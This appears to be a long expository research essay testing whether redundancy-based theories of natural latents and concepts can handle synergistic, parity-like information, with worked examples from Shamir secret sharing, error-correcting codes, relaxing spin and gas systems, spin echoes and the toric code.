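A fact can be absent from each part of a system but present in every pair of parts. Cryptographers build such systems to protect secrets. The theory of concepts could likewise keep redundancy as its test but apply it to groups of parts. "Dog" would then qualify as a concept because many groups of atoms are each enough to identify the animal, even though no single atom is.

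### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a safe way to store a cryptographic key. One accident can destroy a single well-guarded copy, but extra copies give a thief more chances to steal it. Shamir therefore divides the key into n shares, so that any k of them recover it and any k−1 leave all its possible values equally likely. If n is 2k−1, the owner can lose k−1 shares and still recover the key, while a thief who steals k−1 of the remaining k learns nothing about the key.

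The method relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and k fix a polynomial of degree k−1. Suppose k is 2 and the secret is 5. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and works modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The line is f(x) = 5 + 3x, and the first three shares are

f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 = 0, f(3) = 14 = 3 (mod 11)

The holders of the first two shares subtract them to get the slope, 0 − 8 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. The first and third shares are two steps apart and differ by 3 − 8 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is again 3.

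Someone with only the first share knows that the line has the value 8 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 8, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 7, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any slope, so one share gives no information about the secret.

We can apply the theory of natural latents to this example if we add a fourth share, f(4) = 17 = 6 (mod 11), and assume that all 11 secrets are equally likely. Any two shares are then independent, so only a constant latent is strongly redundant across single shares. But the theory's mediation and redundancy conditions also work for groups of variables. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, for example, states them for two disjoint subsets of a larger set.

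Suppose one part consists of shares 1 and 2, and the other of shares 3 and 4. Each pair determines the line, which contains 2 × log₂ 11, or about 6.92 bits. The line in turn fixes every share, so neither pair has any uncertainty left once the line is known. The line is therefore an exact natural latent across the pairs.

The secret alone is not a natural latent. It passes strong redundancy because either pair determines it, but it fails mediation. Someone who knows the secret can work out the slope from one pair and use it to predict the other, so the pairs still share log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits, given the secret. Wentworth and Lorell proved that exact natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so the criterion can only identify the secret and the slope together.

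### Choosing which groups count

Daniel C, a student of applied mathematics who writes on the forum LessWrong, has proposed a general form of this idea. For any collection of subsets of the parts, a latent is redundant over the collection if each subset in it approximately determines the latent. Strong redundancy uses the collection of single parts, and weak redundancy uses the collection of all groups that leave out one part. Each collection corresponds to a point on Williams and Beer's redundancy lattice.

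Daniel C wants the collection to contain many small groups. These aims limit how much a latent can contain. In the four-share example, a latent that each share determines on its own has 0 bits, while one that every pair of shares determines can have 6.92 bits. He suggests adding mediation as a further aim and looking for Pareto-optimal latents, which can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. He offers this as a research direction and hasn't worked out a theorem.

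The groups can differ in size. Shamir describes a company where signing a cheque requires three values of a polynomial. Each executive holds one value, each vice-president two, and the president three. The president can sign alone, a vice-president needs one colleague, and ordinary executives have to act in threes. Parts of a dog also differ in how much they reveal about the animal, since a small stretch of DNA may identify it when a much larger piece of its stomach would not.

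This flexibility makes any function of a system redundant over some collection, since the whole system always determines it. For example, the parity of 100 independent bits is redundant over the collection whose only member is the complete string. Defining "dog" by the groups of atoms that reveal a dog, as Daniel C suggests, therefore describes the concept without explaining why minds would form it. The explanation has to come from a rule about which collections are good enough.

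The lattice itself can't supply that rule. Rauh (2017), in *Secret Sharing and Shared Information*, points out that its points correspond one to one with what cryptographers call access structures, which specify the groups that can recover a secret. For every access structure there is a perfect scheme, in which authorized groups recover the whole secret and all other groups learn nothing. One of Rauh's examples shares a secret bit S among three people using three random bits, Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, where ⊕ means XOR:

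| Person | First bit held | Second bit held |
|---|---|---|
| A | Y₁ | Y₂ ⊕ S |
| B | Y₂ | Y₃ ⊕ S |
| C | Y₃ | Y₁ ⊕ S |

A and B can find S by XORing Y₂ ⊕ S with Y₂, and the other two pairs can do the same with Y₃ and Y₁. None of the three can find S alone. A designer can build a similar system for any point on the lattice, so a latent's position on the lattice doesn't show whether it is natural.

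Rauh also argues that the lattice may be incomplete. An XOR triple has 2 bits of entropy, while three independent bits would have 3, and he counts the difference as 1 bit of redundancy. But that bit isn't located in any of the three variables, so the lattice has no place for it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to divide information into amounts, but it matters less for Daniel C's proposal, which depends only on whether each group determines a latent.

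Overlapping groups, which he allows, cause a different problem. If one group contains parts 1 and 2 and another contains parts 2 and 3, the groups can be independent given a latent only if the latent completely determines part 2, which they share. A theory that uses overlapping groups must therefore either state the mediation condition for individual parts or allow latents that include whatever the groups have in common.

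In an exchange with Daniel C, Ruthenis refined the idea by keeping only information that is redundant across large groups and absent from the smaller pieces of each group. This would exclude the whole line in Shamir's scheme, because the line includes each share's value. But it would not single out the secret. With four shares given out, the values f(0), f(5), f(6), f(7), f(8), f(9) and f(10) and the slope all meet the condition, because any two shares determine all eight quantities and no single share gives information about any of them. Any two of the eight are independent, so the refined rule is as ambiguous as the choice between X+Y and X+2Y.

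f(0) is the secret only because the dealer chose it to be. *Relative generalized Hamming weights of one-point algebraic geometric codes* (2014) gives the general form of linear schemes, which use two codes, or sets of permitted strings, one inside the other. The larger code contains every possible list of shares, and the smaller one contains the lists that stand for a secret of zero. If all secrets are equally likely, the probabilities of the shares depend only on the larger code, so a criterion based only on those probabilities can't identify which smaller code the dealer chose. A defender of natural latents could reasonably say that it shouldn't, since any two holders learn the slope as well as the secret.

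### Recognizing a dog from 2 per cent of its atoms

*Natural Latents The Concepts* already uses groups as parts when it discusses dogs in general. A single dog might have three legs, so the post compares random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs, each large enough to show that dogs usually have four. It hardly matters which dogs go into which set. The atoms of one dog are not interchangeable in this way, which prompted Ruthenis's objection in the comments.

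Wentworth replied that weak redundancy is too weak a condition, because one can lose far more than a single atom and still recognize the dog. He wanted a rule based on random groups of, say, 2 per cent of the atoms. If most such groups are enough to recognize the dog, then the probabilities of the atoms given "dog" should take some simple form, with an error that shrinks as the percentage does. He conceded that the obvious version of the rule fails, because XOR tricks can hide information so that any 2 per cent of the parts are enough to recover it, but any smaller group reveals nothing about it. But he thought such a trick requires parts with exponentially large entropy, and he hoped that a reasonable limit on each part's entropy would make the rule hold.

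That hope can be tested on 1,000 parts, where 2 per cent is 20. The most direct method treats every group of 20 separately. To hide one bit, 19 members of the group receive random bits, and the last member receives whichever bit makes the parity of all 20 equal the secret. This is repeated with fresh random bits for every other group of 20. Each part belongs to about 6.8 × 10³⁹ groups, the number of ways to choose its 19 companions from the other 999 parts, and it has to hold one bit for each group.

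Shamir begins his paper with a mechanical version of the same difficulty. Eleven scientists want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. They need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Splitting a bit separately for every group of six would also take 462 splits, and each scientist would hold 252 bits. Shamir's polynomials avoid this growth because each scientist can use the same share in every group.

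For 1,000 parts and a threshold of 20, the dealer needs a polynomial of degree 19 and a prime number larger than 1,000. The smallest is 1,009, so each part's share holds log₂ 1,009 ≈ 9.98 bits, rather than 10⁴⁰. The size of a share grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts. Shamir notes that 16 bits are enough for as many as 64,000 shares.

These shares break the simple rule. Any 20 of them reveal the secret, but knowing the secret doesn't make the shares independent. If all secrets are equally likely, the 1,000 shares have a total correlation of 980 × 9.98 bits. Conditioning on the secret raises this to 981 × 9.98, or about 9,790 bits. Lowering the threshold to 2, or 0.2 per cent of the parts, doesn't help, because 999 × 9.98 bits remain once the secret is known.

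O-information does not show that small groups of shares carry no information about the secret. For n shares with a threshold of k, where k is less than n, it equals (n − 2k) times the size of one share. With 1,000 shares and a threshold of 20, this is about +9,580 bits, which indicates that redundancy dominates, even though any 19 shares together give no information about the secret.

### How small the parts can be

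The hope might survive if the limit were lower than 10 bits per part. Let t be the largest number such that no t parts give any information about a secret, and let r be the smallest number such that every r parts recover it. Cascudo, Cramer and Xing (2012), in *Bounds on the Threshold Gap in Secret Sharing and its Applications*, prove that if each of n parts can take q values, then

r − t ≥ (n − t + 1)/q

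With n = 1,000, t = 19 and r = 20, the left side is 1, so q must be at least 982. Each part therefore needs at least log₂ 982 ≈ 9.94 bits, so the 9.98 bits in Shamir's scheme are close to the minimum.

The number comes from comparing two different secrets. Any values that 18 shares can take are compatible with both secrets, since so few shares reveal nothing. For each secret, we can independently draw a complete list of shares that includes the same 18 values. At each of the other 982 places, the share has the same distribution in both lists, because that share and the 18 fixed ones make only 19. Two independent draws from one distribution over q values match with probability at least 1/q, so the lists match at 982/q or more of these places on average. But they can never match at two of them, since those two shares and the fixed 18 would be compatible with both secrets, and 20 shares determine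 the secret. So 982/q can't be greater than 1, which means q is at least 982.

Bogdanov, Guo and Komargodski (2016), in *Threshold Secret Sharing Requires a Linear Size Alphabet*, add a bound that is stronger for high thresholds. If any k shares recover a one-bit secret and k−1 reveal nothing, each share needs at least log₂(k+1) bits, for every k from 2 to n−1. Together the two bounds give these minimum sizes for 1,000 parts:

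| Groups that learn nothing | Groups that recover the secret | Values per part, at least | Bits per part, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every single part | Every 20 | 53 | 5.73 |
| Every 10 | Every 20 | 100 | 6.64 |
| Every 19 | Every 20 | 982 | 9.94 |
| Every 998 | Every 999 | 1,000 | 9.97 |
| Every 999 | All 1,000 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary parity, in the last row, needs only 1 bit per part because it doesn't tolerate any loss. If the secret must be recoverable after one part is lost, while 998 parts still reveal nothing, the minimum rises to almost 10 bits per part.

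A limit on size does rule out exact secret sharing when the parts are very small. Suppose the parts are single bits and any 20 of them identify the dog with certainty. By the same matching argument, at most 38 of the 1,000 bits can be completely uninformative on their own. Two lists for different dogs would match at at least half of those bits on average, but they can match at no more than 19.

*Discrepancy for Random Linear Codes* (2026) repeats the standard result that, with a sharp threshold, each share must be at least as long as the secret. If 19 shares reveal nothing and 20 reveal everything, the last share has to supply the whole secret. 10-bit parts could hide a choice among about a thousand kinds of animal this way, but not a detailed description of one.

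However, the bounds assume that every group succeeds, while Wentworth's rule concerns most groups. Consider a row of 1,000 coins that either all match or alternate between heads and tails. The first coin is equally likely to be heads or tails in both cases, so no single coin gives any information about the pattern. Two coins reveal it whenever they are an odd number of places apart. A random group of 20 fails to reveal it only if the coins are all in odd-numbered places or all in even-numbered places, which happens fewer than two times in a million. Each coin has only 1 bit, yet knowing the pattern alone leaves 999 bits of total correlation among the coins.

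The bounds also assume that recovery is certain. In *Secret Sharing with Binary Shares*, Lin, Cheraghchi and colleagues (2018) allow tiny errors. For any two fractions of the shares, such as 1 and 2 per cent, they construct schemes with one-bit shares in which the smaller fraction reveals practically nothing about the secret and the larger one almost always recovers it. The schemes need a large number of shares, and the errors become negligible as that number grows. The matching argument no longer applies because the lists for two secrets can match in many places, provided that a group chosen in advance is very unlikely to fall entirely within those places. For fair, independent bits, a group of 20 would match entirely about once in a million times.

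Even exact schemes don't need large parts if the threshold is slightly blurred. *Blackbox Secret Sharing Revisited* (Cramer and Xing, 2020) constructs schemes whose shares stay the same length as their number grows, provided that the gap between the number of shares that reveal nothing and the number that reveal everything is a fixed fraction of the total. People don't recognize dogs with absolute certainty or at an exact number of atoms, so the blurred versions are closer to the case Wentworth had in mind. Limiting the size of parts also conflicts with the advice to use large chunks as parts, since a macroscopic chunk can hold far more than 10 bits.

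Another repair is to look for the largest latent that most small groups determine. For the row of coins, this latent consists of the pattern and the first coin. These 2 bits determine the whole row, so they mediate exactly, and almost every group of 20 reveals them. In Shamir's scheme, the largest such latent is the entire polynomial, which has about 200 bits. The rule handles both examples, but in Shamir's scheme it returns about twenty times as much information as the secret contains.

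Ruthenis had considered a similar rule about random groups, and he worried mainly that they are often the wrong groups. A reader can usually tell a book's topic from a short passage, but not from the same number of letters picked at random from all over the book. The opposite may be true of a nanomachine, because three atoms from different arms could reveal what it is doing when a whole chunk of one arm could not. A fixed percentage also doesn't suit every part of a system, since a book's chapter titles reveal more about its topic than an anecdote of the same length. He suggested building concepts in levels, so that atoms determine the state of each module and the modules determine the state of the machine, but he admitted that this doesn't quite work either.

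### Parity that people build on purpose

Engineers choose which groups of parts hold redundant information. Suppose a computer stores data on three disks. For each set of corresponding bits, a fourth disk stores a parity bit, chosen to make the total number of ones even. If the three data bits are 1, 0 and 1, the parity bit is 0. If the second disk fails, the surviving bits are 1, 1 and 0, which contain an even number of ones, so the missing bit must be 0. One extra disk protects against the loss of any one of the four, whereas copying every data disk would take three extra disks.

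As with any parity constraint, the weak natural latent is the whole string, which is what the owner of the disks wants to keep. The owner can recover the bit on the second disk from that disk alone or from the other three together. If the data are random, no two of those three disks give any information about that bit. The information is synergistic within the group of three and redundant between that group and the second disk.

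Error-correcting codes extend this to many groups. To protect three random bits a, b and c, one code stores seven bits: a, b, c, a⊕b, a⊕c, b⊕c and a⊕b⊕c. A reader can then find a in four separate ways:

- from a itself
- from b and a⊕b
- from c and a⊕c
- from b⊕c and a⊕b⊕c

Neither bit in any of these pairs gives information about a by itself. The four readings use each stored bit once, so one wrong bit can make only one of them wrong, and a majority vote still gives the right answer. The value of a is synergistic within each pair and redundant across the pairs. Shamir's scheme belongs to the same family because its shares form a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code, a standard type of error-correcting code, as Lin and colleagues explain.

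Across any two of the three pairs, a is an exact natural latent, because nothing else connects them. Across all three, a is still the largest latent that every pair determines, but it no longer mediates between them. Once a is known, the pairs still determine b, c and b⊕c, which form an XOR triple with 1 bit of total correlation. Redundancy across groups therefore recovers the bit that the code protects but not the parity constraint between the groups.

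The engineer knows which bits to combine because the code specifies them. An observer who saw many codewords without knowing the design would find that any two of the seven bits are independent. The observer would have to examine the 35 possible triples to find the 7 that always have even parity.

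## Is synergistic structure rare in physics?

Engineers build parity rules into disks and codes. If such rules are rare in nature, a theory of concepts based on redundancy loses little by missing them. But "rare" could mean that the laws of physics seldom couple many things at once, that physical systems seldom reach states where some information can be found only by looking at many parts together, or that nobody can read such information where it exists. The evidence differs for each claim.

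### Laws that couple a few neighbours

Physicists summarize a system's laws in a Hamiltonian, a formula that gives the energy of every possible state. At thermal equilibrium, the logarithm of a state's probability equals minus its energy divided by the temperature, plus a constant. The terms in the energy therefore limit the kinds of dependence the system's variables can have at equilibrium.

A formula that can describe any distribution over n bits needs 2ⁿ terms, one for each group of bits. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, point out that physics needs very few of these. Its Hamiltonians, including that of the standard model of particle physics, are typically polynomials of degree 2 to 4, so their terms multiply at most four variables together. One reason is that a low-order approximation is often enough when disturbances are small. Another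 is that higher-order terms tend to become negligible for an observer who sees only macroscopic variables.

Locality removes most of the remaining terms, because things directly affect only what is next to them. For example, a general energy of degree 2 for 100 successive readings of air pressure has 5,151 coefficients. If only neighbouring readings interact, 200 are left. If the same rule also holds at every moment, 3 are left.

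At the other extreme, a parity constraint on n bits needs an energy term of degree n. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the energy that favours even parity is minus the product of all n values, and lower-order terms can't replace it. At equilibrium, an energy with at most four variables per term gives the highest-entropy distribution among all those with the same statistics on groups of four. If every group of four bits looks like independent fair coin tosses, that distribution is independent fair coin tosses for all the bits. Such an energy therefore can't impose a parity constraint on five or more bits, provided the observer sees every variable in it.

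That proviso is important because, as Lin and colleagues themselves warn, discarding some of a simple system's variables generally makes the distribution of the rest quite complicated. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects to the emphasis on polynomial order for a different reason. It argues that we need to explain how a network finds functions that recognize dogs from pixels, and low polynomial order doesn't single those out. So knowing that a law is simple in terms of particles may reveal little about which concepts are simple in terms of what people see.

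### Pairwise laws with high-order results

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022) distinguish high-order mechanisms from high-order behaviours, which researchers often conflate, in *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*. A high-order mechanism is a law with terms that couple three or more variables at once. A high-order behaviour is a pattern in the resulting statistics that is found in the whole but not in its parts. They argue that high-order behaviour doesn't require a high-order mechanism.

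Their example has three spins, magnetic units that can each point in one of two directions. Each pair has lower energy when its members point in opposite directions, but all three pairs can't do this at once. At low temperature, the system stays out of the two states in which all three spins match, and the other six are equally likely.

The total correlation is 3 − log₂ 6, or 0.415 bits. Any two spins match in two of the six states, so they share 0.082 bits, and the values for the three pairs add up to 0.245 bits. The total correlation is larger than this sum, as Rosas and colleagues report. Two spins together also give 0.333 bits about the third, about four times what either gives alone.

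They conclude that pairwise statistics can't explain this behaviour, but that is true only if one adds up the mutual information of the pairs. The full pairwise tables do explain it. In these tables, each pair of spins matches a third of the time, so the average number of matching pairs is one. Every state has either one or three matching pairs, so an average of one means that three never occurs. The tables alone therefore rule out the two forbidden states, in which all three spins match, and the most random distribution that fits the tables is the real one. The three spins have synergistic information but no high-order interaction in the strict sense.

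A strict high-order interaction can come from a pairwise law if the observer misses a variable. Suppose the energy of three visible bits x, y and z and a hidden bit h is

E = (x + y + z − 2h)²

Expanding this gives no product of more than two bits. The energy is zero when no visible bits are 1 and h is 0, or when two are 1 and h is 1. It is never zero when an odd number of visible bits are 1. At low temperature, the visible bits therefore take the four strings with an even number of ones with equal probability, which makes them an XOR triple.

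| System at low temperature | Total correlation | Sum over the pairs | O-information | Dependence that the pairs can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three opposed spins | 0.415 | 0.245 | −0.170 | 0 |
| x, y and z with h unseen | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

An observer who can see h finds ordinary dependence between pairs, since x is never 1 unless h is 1. An observer who can't see h finds only the parity rule. The rule also mostly holds at low nonzero temperatures. If each unit of energy makes a state a hundred times less likely, the visible bits have even parity 98 per cent of the time. The three-way interaction that Jansma defines is then about −23.6 for an observer who can't see h and exactly zero for one who can.

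The same trick works for long strings. Six hidden bits with weights 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 can encode half the number of ones in a 100-bit string, so a purely pairwise energy can force the parity of all 100 bits to be even. This energy makes every bit interact with every other. A local version can instead use more hidden bits to store the running parity along the row, one triple of bits at a time.

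In *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, Pérez-Reche (2026) makes the general point that summing out a variable coupled pairwise to several others can leave a term that couples all of those others at once. Conversely, adding a suitable variable can turn any many-body term back into pairwise ones. The order of an interaction therefore depends on which variables the description includes, much as synergy depends on the choice of parts.

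None of this shows that parity rules are common in nature. In the example, the coupling between h and each visible bit has to be exactly twice as strong as the coupling between two visible bits, and opposite in sign. Other values can still leave some three-way interaction, but the pairs generally no longer look independent. Common kinds of hidden influence may not produce synergy. Pérez-Reche reports a theorem by Abril-Bermúdez and colleagues about variables that don't interact but share a fluctuating environment. If the environment is Gaussian and its influence doesn't change over time, it creates only redundancy. Synergy requires an influence that changes over time or direct interaction among the variables.

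High-order laws are just as poor a guide to high-order information. If three spins with values +1 and −1 must add up to 1, their product is always −1, so a three-body term in the energy is constant and has no effect. When such terms do have an effect, its size is hard to predict. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) found that synergy depends in a complicated, non-linear way on the balance between low-order and high-order mechanisms, and that low-order measurements do not detect it.

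Pairwise models have nevertheless described nature remarkably well. Jansma mentions two possible reasons: pairwise models may be sufficient when the couplings have a certain strength and density, or researchers may not have looked enough for anything else. The models' success is good evidence for the rarity of synergistic structure only if the first reason is correct.

### Where a gas keeps its past

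Systems approaching equilibrium are different. When a gas is released from one half of a box and fills the whole, its thermodynamic entropy rises by 1 bit per molecule. Yet under the laws of mechanics, the entropy of the complete probability distribution of an isolated gas never changes. *The correlation production in thermodynamics* (Li, 2018) explains the difference. Observers measure quantities like density and pressure, which depend on the separate distributions of position and momentum, and the entropy of those distributions does rise. An equal amount of correlation builds up where these measurements don't detect it.

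In a gas without collisions, the correlation is between each molecule's own position and momentum. Suppose someone releases the gas from either the left or the right half of its container, with equal probability. Much later, the molecules have spread throughout the container, so a molecule's position gives almost no information about which half it started in, and its velocity gives none. But someone who knows both, and how long ago the gas was released, can trace the molecule back to its starting point. The one bit specifying the starting half is synergistic over position and velocity. It is also redundant across the gas, because it can be recovered from any molecule.

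The difficulty is measuring the velocity precisely enough. In the simplest version, a molecule that leaves one end of the box re-enters at the other. If the box is 1 metre long and 1,000 seconds have passed, an error of half a millimetre per second in the velocity moves the inferred starting point from one half to the other. A typical air molecule travels at several hundred metres per second, so the observer would need to know its velocity to better than one part in a million, and even more precisely as more time passes.

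When molecules collide, tracing one back requires knowing about the molecules it struck and those they had struck earlier. Li finds that the hidden correlation is now between molecules and again accounts for the rise in entropy. *Prolegomena to a non-equilibrium quantum statistical mechanics* explains the rise in the same way for perfume escaping from a bottle. Neither calculation shows how many molecules an observer would have to examine together, because total correlation doesn't distinguish redundancy from synergy. Either way, the growth of errors that Wentworth described for colliding balls makes the information inaccessible in practice.

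The correlations are real, however. If someone could reverse the velocity of every molecule, the gas would return to the half it came from, whereas a gas at true equilibrium with the same density and pressure would stay spread out.

### A spin system that computes parities

Lindgren and Olbrich (2017), in *The approach towards equilibrium in a reversible Ising dynamics model*, study a model simple enough to show what form the hidden information takes. It is an infinite row of spins, written as 0 or 1, whose energy depends only on whether neighbouring spins match. At each time step, every other spin flips if its two neighbours differ, which is when flipping leaves the energy unchanged. The remaining spins are updated the same way at the next step.

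Flipping a spin when its neighbours differ is the same as replacing it with the parity of itself and both neighbours, so after one step an updated spin is the parity of three starting spins. Lindgren and Olbrich prove that after t steps of this local, energy-conserving rule, every spin is the parity of either 2t − 1 or 2t + 1 adjacent starting spins, a stretch that grows over time.

Suppose each spin starts as 1 with probability 0.2, independently of the others. After ten steps, the proportion of ones is 0.499979, so the row has lost almost all of its visible bias. An observer who looks at short blocks would estimate the entropy at 0.904 bits per spin, the equilibrium value for that energy. But the rule is reversible, so the true value is still 0.722 bits, as it was at the start. The difference of 0.18 bits per spin is in correlations across blocks of about 2t spins after t steps.

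Finding part of this information takes fewer spins than the size of the blocks suggests. Whether two neighbours match is the parity of their spins, and under this rule the places where neighbours differ travel along the row unchanged, half in each direction. Two places that started side by side are correlated because they share a starting spin, and they remain correlated as they move apart. After 50 steps, whether a pair of neighbours differs is therefore correlated with whether another pair about 100 places away differs. Each pair differs 32 per cent of the time, and both differ 16 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent if they were independent. Any three of the four spins look almost exactly as they would at equilibrium.

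These groups of four account for about 0.05 of the missing 0.18 bits per spin, and larger groups account for the rest. An observer who knows the rule and the elapsed time knows which spins to compare. Anyone else has to search for the right combination, as with an unfamiliar code, but here the combination also changes at every step.

So local laws do produce high-order information, and in this model they produce it from an ordinary starting state. Relaxing systems in general probably contain a lot of it, although an exact solution for one row of spins can't prove that. Real systems are never perfectly isolated, and Li shows that much of the correlation is between the system and its surroundings, so even measuring the whole system would miss it.

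### What a spin echo recovers

Experimenters have recovered some hidden information of this kind. In 1950, Erwin Hahn discovered the spin echo in atomic nuclei, which behave like tiny magnets. A pulse of radio waves sets the nuclei in a liquid turning in step, and together they give off a measurable signal. The magnetic field is slightly uneven, so nuclei in different places turn at different rates. They soon point in all directions and the signal fades.

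In the usual version of the experiment, another pulse then reverses the angle each nucleus has built up. If one nucleus has turned 1,000 degrees relative to a steady reference and another has turned 1,300, the pulse changes these angles to −1,000 and −1,300. After an equal wait, the nuclei have again turned 1,000 and 1,300 degrees, so both are back at zero. This works for any rate of turning, so the signal briefly returns.

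While the signal is absent, working out the direction in which all the nuclei started requires both the angle of a nucleus and the strength of the field at that nucleus. Neither is enough alone. As with the gas without collisions, the information is synergistic within each particle and redundant across particles. The experimenter doesn't have to measure any single nucleus, because one pulse has the right effect on all of them. Information that is hard to read can be easy to recover if a single operation undoes the scrambling.

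Li cites the echo as a special case in which an apparent rise in entropy reverses. The echo doesn't support a stronger claim about correlations among many particles. In *More on the demons of thermodynamics*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Jeener (2023) stresses that Hahn explained his results using non-interacting spins in an uneven field, and that this explanation implies no violation of the second law. The echo restores the relation between each spin and its own surroundings. When molecules drift to places with a different field, or spins disturb one another, the pulse no longer cancels the angles exactly and the echo is weaker.

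### Parity as a phase of matter

The hidden correlations in a gas or a row of spins keep changing, so a defender of redundancy can say that people don't have concepts for such things. Topological order is a harder case because it involves parities that stay fixed. The standard example is Alexei Kitaev's toric code model.

One model has a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, on every edge of a square grid. Measuring the qubits in the standard way gives a 0 or a 1 for each. The energy includes a term for every grid point, which is lowest when the four qubits on the edges that meet there have even parity. When all these terms are at their lowest, an even number of the edges that give a 1 meet at each point, so those edges form closed loops. The energy also includes a four-qubit term for every square. At the lowest energy, these terms put the system in a quantum superposition of all loop patterns,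 and a measurement is equally likely to find any of them.

Each law in the toric code couples only four neighbouring qubits, so the code satisfies both locality and the degree-4 limit that Lin and colleagues describe. Yet the parities extend to any distance, because closed loops cross the edge of a region an even number of times, however large the region is.

This constraint affects the entropy of the region. Suppose k of the grid points have some of their four qubits inside the region and some outside. At each of these points, the inside qubits must have the same parity as the outside qubits, so the region and its surroundings share k parity bits. These bits are random except that their sum must be even, because adding them to the even parities of the points wholly inside counts every qubit in the region twice. The shared entropy is therefore k − 1 bits.

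The missing bit is the topological entanglement entropy. Physicists usually measure entropy with natural logarithms, where 1 bit is ln 2, or about 0.693. To isolate it from the rest of the entropy, they divide a region into three parts A, B and C and calculate

S_topo = S_A + S_B + S_C − S_AB − S_BC − S_AC + S_ABC

Here S_AB is the entropy of A and B together, and so on. This is the formula for the O-information of three variables, with quantum entropies in place of Shannon's. Ordinary correlations across the boundaries cancel out, just as dependence between isolated pairs adds nothing to O-information. The toric code gives −ln 2, or −1 bit, the same value as an XOR triple.

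### Measuring the missing bit

Satzinger, Liu and colleagues created this state with 31 superconducting qubits on Google's Sycamore processor (*Realizing topologically ordered states on a quantum processor*, 2021). They started with every qubit at 0, which already satisfies the parity rule at each grid point. For each of the grid's 12 squares, they put one qubit into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, then used two-qubit gates to make the other qubits around the square flip along with it. Each square added a small loop in a superposition of present and absent, so the 12 squares together produced a superposition of 2¹² loop patterns.

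They then checked each four-qubit parity by running the circuit 10,000 times. After they corrected for errors in reading out the qubits, the average was 0.92 on a scale where 1 means always even and 0 means random, so a typical parity was right about 96 per cent of the time.

To measure entropy, they rotated individual qubits at random and analyzed the statistics of the outcomes over many rotations. This method gives the second Rényi entropy, which is closely related to the ordinary entropy, and needs fewer measurements than fully reconstructing the quantum state. They applied the formula for S_topo to small blocks of qubits in different parts of the grid.

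| Size of block, in qubits | Number of blocks | Average S_topo, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 14 | −0.89 |
| 2 × 3 | 20 | −0.90 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | −0.95 |
| Toric code in theory | | −1 |
| State without topological order | | 0 |

The results are close to the ideal value and far from zero, but they come from blocks of at most nine qubits. Extending them to larger blocks relies on the theory of the toric code. The gates produced the state directly, so the experiment also doesn't show that a material would settle into that state and stay there.

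*Simulating Topological Order on Quantum Processors* (2025), a review, describes several successful measurements on the toric code, some using randomized measurements and others a full reconstruction of the state. It also reports a measured value between −ln 2 and −ln(1 + φ²), where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. The lower limit, about −1.29 nats or −1.86 bits, is the theoretical value for a more complicated phase called Fibonacci order. The missing information therefore doesn't have to be a whole number of bits, and parity is only the simplest case.

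### Why heat is a problem

Heat makes some of the four-qubit parities odd. The parity around a large loop is the combined parity of all the grid points inside it, so violations add up as misread bits do. If each point is odd 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the constraint on a loop around 100 points produces only about 0.013 bits of total correlation instead of 1. Cooling the system makes violations much rarer, but at any temperature above absolute zero a large enough loop has a nearly random parity. The local chain of pairwise triples has the same weakness, since each triple can introduce an error into the running parity.

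With suitable edges, the grid has two lowest-energy states and can store a bit. Satzinger and colleagues prepared such a grid with 25 qubits in five rows of five. In a standard measurement, the stored bit is the parity of a row, and any four qubits in that row give no information about it. Engineers like these codes because a disturbance in one small area can't change the bit without leaving odd parities behind. But odd parities can move. Flipping a line of qubits creates an odd parity at each end, and making the line longer takes no more energy. If heat extends the line across the whole grid, the odd parities disappear at the edges, and none are left to show that the stored bit has changed.

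An ordinary magnet protects its bit better. Heat can reverse the magnet only by creating a patch of reversed spins and enlarging it, and the energy of the patch's boundary grows as the patch does. Every region also shows which way the magnet points, so an observer can read the bit in many places. The magnet is stable and the information is redundant for the same reason, which is that neighbouring spins tend to align.

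The toric code needs something outside it to find violations and fix them before they spread. Satzinger and colleagues tested a simple form of this. They measured every qubit once, used the local parities to locate likely errors, and corrected the result afterwards. This reduced errors in the stored bit by a factor of about 5 on the 25-qubit grid and about 3 on a nine-qubit grid. The remaining error was 3.0 per cent on both grids, slightly below the 3.4 per cent for a single physical qubit. They noted that repeated correction during storage was not yet experimentally possible.

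### Is this a counterexample to redundancy?

The toric code shows that a lasting macroscopic fact need not show up in each small region. At low enough temperature, or with active error correction, the stored bit is as definite and durable as a magnet's direction, but no small region contains it. A search for strong redundancy across small regions would therefore miss it.

The 25-qubit grid is much less of a problem for redundancy across groups. In its standard layout, the local parity rules give every row the same parity. This shared parity bit is synergistic over the five qubits in a row and redundant across the five rows, so an observer who treats rows as parts can read it from any of them. It is an exact natural latent for rows 1, 3 and 5, because nothing else connects rows that aren't adjacent. Ruthenis's recipe, which looks for synergy within groups and then redundancy between them,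 fits this grid better than it fits an object like a dog.

An observer can also learn the rule that defines the phase from local measurements. Repeated measurements of the four qubits around any grid point will show even parity, so the observer can deduce the parity of a large loop without measuring it. Only the stored bit requires a measurement that spans the grid.

The toric code is evidence that such facts are rare, which favours the defenders of redundancy. Satzinger and colleagues describe topologically ordered states as extremely hard to realize in both materials and engineered systems. Creatures that live at room temperature and evolved without quantum processors had no opportunity to form a concept of such a state. This reasoning does not extend to their own bodies, because living cells spend energy maintaining delicate arrangements and correcting errors.

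## Synergy measured in genes, neurons and brains

Only measurement can show whether any of the arrangements living cells maintain resemble parity. Most of the evidence comes from nerve cells, which researchers can record in groups, and from yeast, whose genes they can delete in chosen combinations.

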